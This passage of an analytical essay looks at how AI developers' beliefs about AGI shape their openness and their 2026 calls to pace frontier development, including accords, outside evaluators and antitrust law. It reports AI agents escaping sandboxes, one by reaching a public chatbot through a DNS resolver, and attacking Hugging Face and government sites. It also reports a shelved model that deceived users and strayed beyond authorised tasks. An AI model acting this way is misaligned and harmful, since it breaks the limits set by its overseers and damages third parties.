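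SSI, which has no product, partly supports both hypotheses, since its secrecy fits the nearness hypothesis and its lack of public hostility fits the commercial one. Sutskever said that having no product spares a company the "rat race" and its "difficult trade-offs". But SSI has also had few opportunities for hostility, because it has no customers to compete for and no model that it could stop a rival from using.

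Having no product can even help a company race. Sutskever argued that SSI's research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked, because the rivals spend much of their money on sales staff, product features and serving customers. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total by then.

Sutskever was more hopeful than most about cooperation. He predicted that fierce competitors would increasingly work together on safety, and called the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models a small first step. He expected companies to become "much more paranoid" when AI starts to feel powerful, and said that even the people building it have trouble imagining such AI in advance. If he is right, forecasts of AGI do little to make developers cooperate, and the shared-danger effect will begin only when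 they can see the danger in a working system.

This is a problem for SSI's original plan to release nothing before superintelligence, because a company that builds in private keeps the evidence from everyone else. When Patel asked whether the plan still stood, Sutskever answered "Maybe" and said that one reason to change it was the value of letting people see powerful AI.

### A believer that gives its models away

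DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for four hours in May 2026. The fullest English account of his answers is The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of an unofficial record that Liang has not confirmed. He was asking for money, so he may have exaggerated, but he also put up 40 percent of the 50 billion yuan funding round himself.

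Liang expects AI to speed up AI research. He said that DeepSeek's first aim for a new model was for it to help build the next one, and that progress could become "non-linear" as a result. Yet DeepSeek has released every model since R1, which made the company famous in January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the model, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang told investors his most advanced models would probably stay open too.

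If expecting recursive self-improvement were enough to make a developer secretive, DeepSeek would be a closed company. What Liang doesn't seem to expect is a decisive winner. He told investors that AGI has "no critical point", that AI companies will not make windfall profits, and that they differ only in time and cost. Years earlier he had argued that "any moat created by closed source AI will be short-lived", in a remark quoted in UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*

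These views fit the repeated-game example, in which a short timeline alone did not end cooperation. DeepSeek is therefore strong evidence against the claim that believing in AGI is enough to stop a developer from sharing, but not against the narrower claim that believing in a winner-takes-all AGI is enough.

Fear of a shared disaster doesn't explain DeepSeek's openness either. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. DeepSeek publishes the kind of capability research that a worried developer might hold back, so its openness isn't evidence that it would join a slowdown.

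DeepSeek has little revenue to lose. In February 2025 it calculated that a day's use of its models would bring in $562,027 if everyone paid full price, or about $205 million a year. By 2026, Liang was talking about a few hundred million dollars of business revenue. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter.

But DeepSeek has kept its models open as its commercial interests have grown. A 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, describes it as the only one of seven leading Chinese start-ups that had given up trying to "want it all", with no outside capital and no firm plan to make money. Two years later Liang told his new investors, "we want it all". He planned to list the company on a stock market, though ChinaTalk reports that he delayed this after the leak. His commitment would be harder to keep if public shareholders asked why competitors can sell DeepSeek's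 models without paying for them.

### Two companies with other income

In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, predicted that AI would rival humans in five years, Fortune reported. Google DeepMind took part in none of the hostile acts listed earlier for 2023 to 2026. Its parent company, Alphabet, often invests in potential rivals instead. Alphabet is among SSI's backers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). When the chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues left in August 2026 to start their own company, Google agreed to invest in it too, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

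A rich company can afford to own part of whichever developer wins. This makes public quarrels less useful to it, but doesn't make it open. Google DeepMind still delays papers it considers strategic. Its income from search also didn't protect its staff from the pressures of the race. The headline of Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributes Google DeepMind's troubles to these pressures.

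It is also unclear whose beliefs matter at Google. Hassabis became chairman in August 2026. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had long been handing over Google's Gemini models to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind. ChinaTalk, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography, describes Hassabis as disappointed that he no longer had the deciding vote on what DeepMind made. In his first message as head of DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu promised to "double down" on Gemini, research and products (Engadget, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026). A lab leader who believes AGI is near may have little influence on how the company treats its rivals.

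Meta is more informative because its position changed. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta could give away its Llama models because it didn't make money by selling access to them. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

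Meta still made nearly all its money from advertising, so its leader's expectations had changed more than its revenue had. Of the five cases, this one fits the nearness hypothesis best. But Llama 4 had disappointed users in the meantime, and Meta had spent heavily on new researchers, who may have wanted a different policy. Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason, which would also fit the shared-danger hypothesis. However, less than two weeks earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU code, citing legal uncertainty, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

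### A company that sells AI without promising AGI

Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It sells models to businesses and governments, many of which want an alternative to American suppliers. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI and that talk of it was "about creating God".

Mistral depends on AI sales as much as Anthropic does, but it shares far more of its technology. In December 2025 it released the weights of Mistral Large 3, then its flagship. It had kept an earlier model, Medium 3, for paying customers, so its openness seems to depend on what it can sell. It is similarly practical about safety rules. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU code, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other executives in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act, the law behind the code.

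If revenue alone determined conduct, Mistral would be as closed as Anthropic, but it is more open. Belief alone would explain Mistral's openness but not DeepSeek's. Mistral and DeepSeek are both behind the leading American companies.

### Why companies that are behind open their work

A small company has few sales to lose by giving its models away. Suppose any company that releases its best model loses a fifth of its AI revenue, as customers start running the model themselves, but gains $100 million a quarter in new business, such as hosting and support. A company with $75 million in quarterly revenue would lose $15 million and come out $85 million ahead. Anthropic, with $17 billion, would lose $3.4 billion and gain the same $100 million.

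The new business can come from cloud services, which Alibaba sells for running models built on its open Qwen models. Outside developers have built about 180,000 such models, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. Free models also put pressure on the leader's prices, which leaves it less money for pulling further ahead. A company that publishes can also attract researchers it couldn't otherwise afford, as OpenAI did when it was trying to catch up with DeepMind.

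None of this requires any view about AGI, so it explains why DeepSeek and Mistral behave alike despite their different beliefs. It doesn't explain Meta, which was still trying to catch up in July 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, and yet had become less open. A company that is behind has less to lose by being open, but if it expects to take the lead soon, it may want to keep its methods secret so that rivals don't have them when it does.

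### Size, country and salesmanship

SSI may stay out of joint safety work because it is small and has no released model for a rival to test. But small companies can be open about their work. Like SSI, Thinking Machines Lab is a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, with Nvidia as an investor. It publishes research and sells tools for customising models, and its partnership with Nvidia includes plans to widen access to open models. Selling tools may have made it more open, since customers need to know how a tool works before they will use it.

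National circumstances could explain some of DeepSeek's conduct. American export controls limit the chips it can buy, so it gains from letting customers run its models on their own hardware. Foreign companies that would not send their data to China can also use a model they have downloaded. Liang expects China to supply the world with cheap AI, and ChinaTalk describes him as seeing value in supporting Beijing's aim of technological independence. The Forum has only American members, so DeepSeek's absence from it is weak evidence about its willingness to cooperate.

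The placements in the table also rely on what leaders say about AGI, which may be a sales pitch. Sutskever and Liang were using their beliefs to raise money, and talk of superintelligence helped Zuckerberg recruit. Mensch's scepticism could be marketing too, because it appeals to customers who want dependable tools and are tired of grand promises. Liang's 20 billion yuan and SSI's refusal to be bought are better evidence, but they show conviction about AI's value more clearly than they show when either founder expects AGI.

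Seven companies are too few to prove much, even with perfect information about their beliefs. Only DeepSeek, one of the six believers, and Mistral, the only sceptic, have recently released the weights of their best models. This is only weak support for the nearness hypothesis, because if two of the seven companies were picked at random, the sceptic would be one of them 29 percent of the time. Revenue doesn't explain the releases any better, since one of the four companies with much at stake has released its weights and so has one of the three with little.

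The two open companies are also the only two outside the United States, so nationality fits perfectly. A trait shared by two of the seven companies has a 1 in 21 chance of matching this well by luck. But anyone who tried ten unrelated traits of this kind would have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck.

The companies aren't independent of each other either. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and SSI, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Mistral's founders came from two of the others. These founders may have brought habits of secrecy or openness from their earlier companies.

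Tracking one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its country and founder usually stay the same. Meta closed its best models as its leader came to expect superintelligence, while DeepSeek kept its models open as its commercial ambitions grew. Both cases count slightly against a purely commercial explanation. DeepSeek would be a much better test if it took the lead, because it would then have something to lose by sharing. If Liang kept publishing, the most likely reason would be his belief that no one can win AGI outright.

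## The calls to slow down since July 2026

In the second half of 2026, leaders of the largest American developers said that AGI was close or had arrived, but they also asked for slower progress. This period is the closest thing so far to a test of whether believing AGI is near ends cooperation. The results are hard to interpret because the period also included a serious accident, an American election and two planned share sales.

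The table separates what developers said from what they did alone and what they did together.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if rivals verifiably did the same | Words |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of rival developers ask for tools to slow AI | Words |
| Late July | OpenAI stops training for two weeks | Unilateral act |
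| 12 September | Amodei proposes pacing; Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree | Words |
| Mid-September | OpenAI says it has been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Joint work on undisclosed terms |
| 25 September | OpenAI stops training again | Unilateral act |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unilateral act |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Joint promise that nobody can enforce |
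| October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company | Separate contracts |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model | Unilateral act |

None of these is a binding agreement between developers to slow down.

### The Hugging Face attack and the staff statement

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment without internet access, and that hundreds of them took part in the attack. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

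A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of OpenAI and its rivals published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

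The statement did not ask any company to slow down, so signing it committed nobody to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause now. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some apparently thought signing could hurt them. But Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so signing was hardly an act of defiance against management.

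The statement is about AI that automates AI research, not about agents that escape. Anthropic had raised the same concern on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code and called for a way to pause development worldwide. The attack may have persuaded more people to sign the statement, but it was not the source of the statement's argument.

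### OpenAI's two halts and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped training for two weeks from late July while it improved its security, and announced the pause on 18 August. On 20 September another agent escaped. It was supposed to search for information without using the internet, but found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Five days later OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models a second time. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the agent escaped and planned to start a new one.

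OpenAI delayed its frontier work in both cases without waiting for a rival to do the same, which is more than most sceptics would have predicted. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident" in its added safeguards, and that it expected to stop again as new problems emerged (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

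OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop. Kahn reports that some of its agents' cyberattacks had affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Any company would have to find such a fault before it lost the trust of customers and regulators. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services kept running throughout, so the halts did not cost it any immediate sales.

Anthropic's agents had caused smaller incidents of the same kind. In response, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential.

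OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote on 28 September that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than OpenAI would accept and had trouble keeping to the tasks that users had authorised. Withholding a finished model costs money, so this is better evidence of restraint than any statement. But a model that deceives its users is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it too. The decision cost OpenAI only weeks of sales, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

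### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check what it was doing. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

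Amodei gave two reasons for writing. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so safety researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two with them. If he is right, the same delay improves safety more when AGI is near than when it is far off. The formal models leave out this reason for the shared-danger hypothesis.

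Musk, Altman and Hassabis all replied to the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

The four leaders endorsed pacing too quickly to have agreed on details. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". A developer could spend another week on tests, or cut its training compute by half, and call either one pacing. Each leader may therefore have had a different sacrifice in mind, or none.

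The plan may also allow a shorter delay than Amodei wants. He hoped to gain a year or two, but wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects that didn't slow down would pull ahead. If Doctorow's estimate of a four-month lead is right, American developers could slow down by about four months in total. A longer delay would require a deal with China or a much larger lead, which Amodei hopes to get from stricter controls on chip exports.

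David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the calls to slow down were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that serve them.

### Shared work, an accord and outside evaluators

A few days after the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays this from Bloomberg. If Lehane's dates are right, the work began before Amodei's essay and soon after the Hugging Face attack. But Lehane did not describe what the companies were sharing or testing, and only OpenAI's version is public. The work may have been little more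 than the warnings the companies had been exchanging since 2025.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control: a developer should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

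The accord was the widest joint promise of the period, and it included Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code a year earlier. But it mentions no limit on the pace of development and creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

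Evaluators inside the companies, who would have badges, desks and company laptops, may matter more because they could eventually tell one developer whether another is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies can benefit from revealing their internal progress in this way. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same.

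Both companies followed through. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Transluce. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask for delays in publication. Including Transluce was a real concession, because in September it had publicly embarrassed OpenAI by saying that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange.

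Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that banks heed their supervisors because a government can punish them, whereas nobody can punish Anthropic for ignoring METR. This is a strong objection to replacing regulation with evaluators, but a weaker one to having evaluators report what companies do. Companies that want to slow down together mainly need to know whether the others have done so, and they can learn that from a report that carries no penalty.

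### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

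Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller experiments during the delay, its rivals keep training, and the date a dangerous capability first appears depends on whichever company is ahead.

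The delay could still be expensive for Anthropic. Suppose, as in the extreme case considered earlier, that all its growth comes from better models and that its revenue grows by 50 percent a quarter. Once a six-week delay affected sales, revenue would be about 17 percent lower at any given date. A quarter that would have brought in $25.5 billion would bring in about $21 billion. The true cost is probably much smaller, but companies ask for joint action because one developer can lose billions of dollars by waiting and give everyone else only a few more days.

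The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how much each model helps to build the next. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, Anthropic loses a little over two days of research at the new speed by waiting two weeks to use it. If the model doubles the speed of research, Anthropic loses seven days. The rule therefore does little now but would slow Anthropic more as recursive self-improvement sped up, which is when Amodei thinks restraint matters most.

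According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Dario Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. This is roughly what one would expect from a company in a race, which will accept only a short delay unless its rivals have to accept a long one too.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, regardless of its safety efforts. Amodei defends a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes good practices fashionable and its competitors copy them to attract staff. He admits that this works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a full pause as impractical and undesirable.

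### Releases, share sales and spending on compute

Developers kept releasing models between these announcements. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nine days before Altman endorsed pacing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models about a week later. Anthropic paused general releases three weeks after putting its best model on sale, when it had the least to lose by pausing.

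Some of the year's delays were involuntary, so they are not evidence of cooperation. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI postponed its public offering, citing its safety work, but kept raising money. Basu reports that in late September it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic went ahead with its public offering in November. In its leaked prospectus, it laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic fears these risks, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

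Investors seem to have expected a general slowdown to be costly. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that shares in AI companies fell in the week after Amodei's first essay. When Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. They had dipped below the offering price the week before and may have been recovering anyway, but investors did not see the delay as a disaster for the company.

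Spending on computing power did not fall. Alphabet raised its planned AI investment again with its third-quarter results, and Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. This is the strongest evidence from these months against the idea that the leaders had decided on a long slowdown, although companies order chips years in advance.

### Why the law makes a joint slowdown risky

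Antitrust law might deter even companies that trusted each other completely from slowing down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any benefits. These include agreements to limit output, because companies usually make them to raise prices.

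A joint pause is an agreement not to develop or release products, so a court could well treat it as a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that safety would be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. When engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding among themselves by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI might be different because a disaster would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company that relied on this argument would face years of litigation and owe triple damages if it lost.

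The features that would make a pause work also make it legally risky. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test. If each developer decides for itself, they have no agreement and face little legal risk, but none can be sure the others will stop. If they all sign a contract with notification, checks and penalties, the pause is credible, but prosecutors can use the contract as evidence. In an intermediate version, which Felstead considers easier to defend, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses.

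Anthropic and OpenAI have unintentionally taken a step towards that version, since METR now works inside both. But METR can only report on them, and giving it the power to make either company stop would bring back some of the legal risk.

Reformers have proposed several remedies:

- Congress could require developers to stop at certain danger thresholds. Felstead thinks this would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.
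- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance. In Lawfare, Felstead proposed that they promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration.
- Congress could grant a narrow exemption. Kitson describes a bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would cover the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would not cover a slowdown.
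- Companies could use an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University discusses. It treats joint research more leniently when the work comes before any commercial product. But Congress wrote it for companies that want to do research together, so it would give little protection to companies that promise each other not to do research.

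A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance.

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after the endorsements. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only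 to the companies doing so collectively.

The claim that there was an agreement looks weak on the public evidence. The leaders endorsed a general idea without settling how much anyone would slow down, and the companies launched new models soon afterwards. But the suit may still discourage cooperation, because any executive who replies warmly to a rival's safety proposal after September knows that a lawyer may quote the reply in court.

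Altman wrote that OpenAI did not believe it had "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to do safety work. Lehane pointed out that competing airlines and aircraft makers have worked together on safety for decades. They are right that most of what developers have done so far, including joint tests, the use of outside evaluators and each company's own delays, needed no exemption or new law. But if they also mean a binding limit on the pace of development, they are wrong, because that is the part of Amodei's plan that carries the legal risk. Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations.

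A company that did not want to slow down could also use antitrust law as an excuse indefinitely. One sign of whether a company is sincere is whether it supports a law that would impose the delay on everyone, which would remove the antitrust problem. Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November. OpenAI has backed several bills aimed at catastrophic incidents, but support for safety requirements does not show that it would support a mandatory slowdown.

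### Fear, self-interest or an accident

Fear seems to have overcome some of the rivalry. People at companies that normally compete for staff and customers signed the same statement. OpenAI stopped training twice and withheld a model. Anthropic delayed its next model while it was ahead, even though it had not had an accident of its own. These acts are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the nearness hypothesis, in which developers who expect AGI soon accept increasing risk to avoid being overtaken.

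Despite their fear, rival companies took only cheap steps together. Each company took the expensive ones alone and kept them short. This pattern matches what the worked examples would predict for companies that want a joint slowdown but doubt that the others will keep to it. It would also fit companies that wanted credit for caution while spending as little as possible.

Sceptics think the calls were about regulation. Amodei's competitors would bear the cost of the regulation he wants, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued even before the September essay that his warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. Karpf adds that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown would tend to keep the companies in their current order, which benefits the leader.

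The political calendar supports a milder version of this suspicion, that the companies might be acting out of self-interest without wanting to shut out competitors. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to propose rules they can accept. Berkowitz notes that the leaders spoke 51 days before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on the most advanced AI. By the time of Amodei's second essay, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Parekh treats the essay as an early contribution to the rules they may write in 2027.

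Amodei's proposals fit the stronger accusation less well. He opposes using federal rules to stop states from passing stricter ones, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with the new law. A company looking for protection would usually want the opposite on both points. Anthropic's delay also helps its rivals, since a leader that waits alone gives up part of its lead. Both companies partly passed Sacks's test, because they slowed down before any law required it. How much credit they deserve depends on how one values a two-week halt, a model shelved for some weeks and a training delay worth 2 to 3 days.

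The suspicion of self-interest could also fit a company in any position. Anthropic would supposedly gain from a slowdown because it was ahead, but OpenAI and SpaceXAI could gain from one because they were behind and needed time to catch up. A company's agreement to slow down is therefore not much evidence that it acted out of self-interest.

An accident explains the timing of OpenAI's actions better than fear of AGI or a plan for regulation does. OpenAI stopped training within about a week of discovering the Hugging Face attack, and within five days of the second escape. Its leaders had talked about AGI for years without doing anything similar. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking other systems. The executives appear to have acted after the danger became real, much as Sutskever had predicted.

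The accident explains much less of what Anthropic did. The company called for a way to pause in June, before the attack, and its November delay followed no particular incident. Both times, it said the reason was that AI was starting to build its successors. Coxon's resignation in early September also put Anthropic's leaders under internal pressure, but that cannot explain what they said in June.

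The reaction to the accident also depended partly on the belief that AGI was near. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, and a company that expected slow progress could have repaired its sandbox and carried on. Amodei found it frightening because he imagined the same behaviour in a model from six to 12 months later. Leaders who expected such models soon saw the contained break-in as a warning about their next product.
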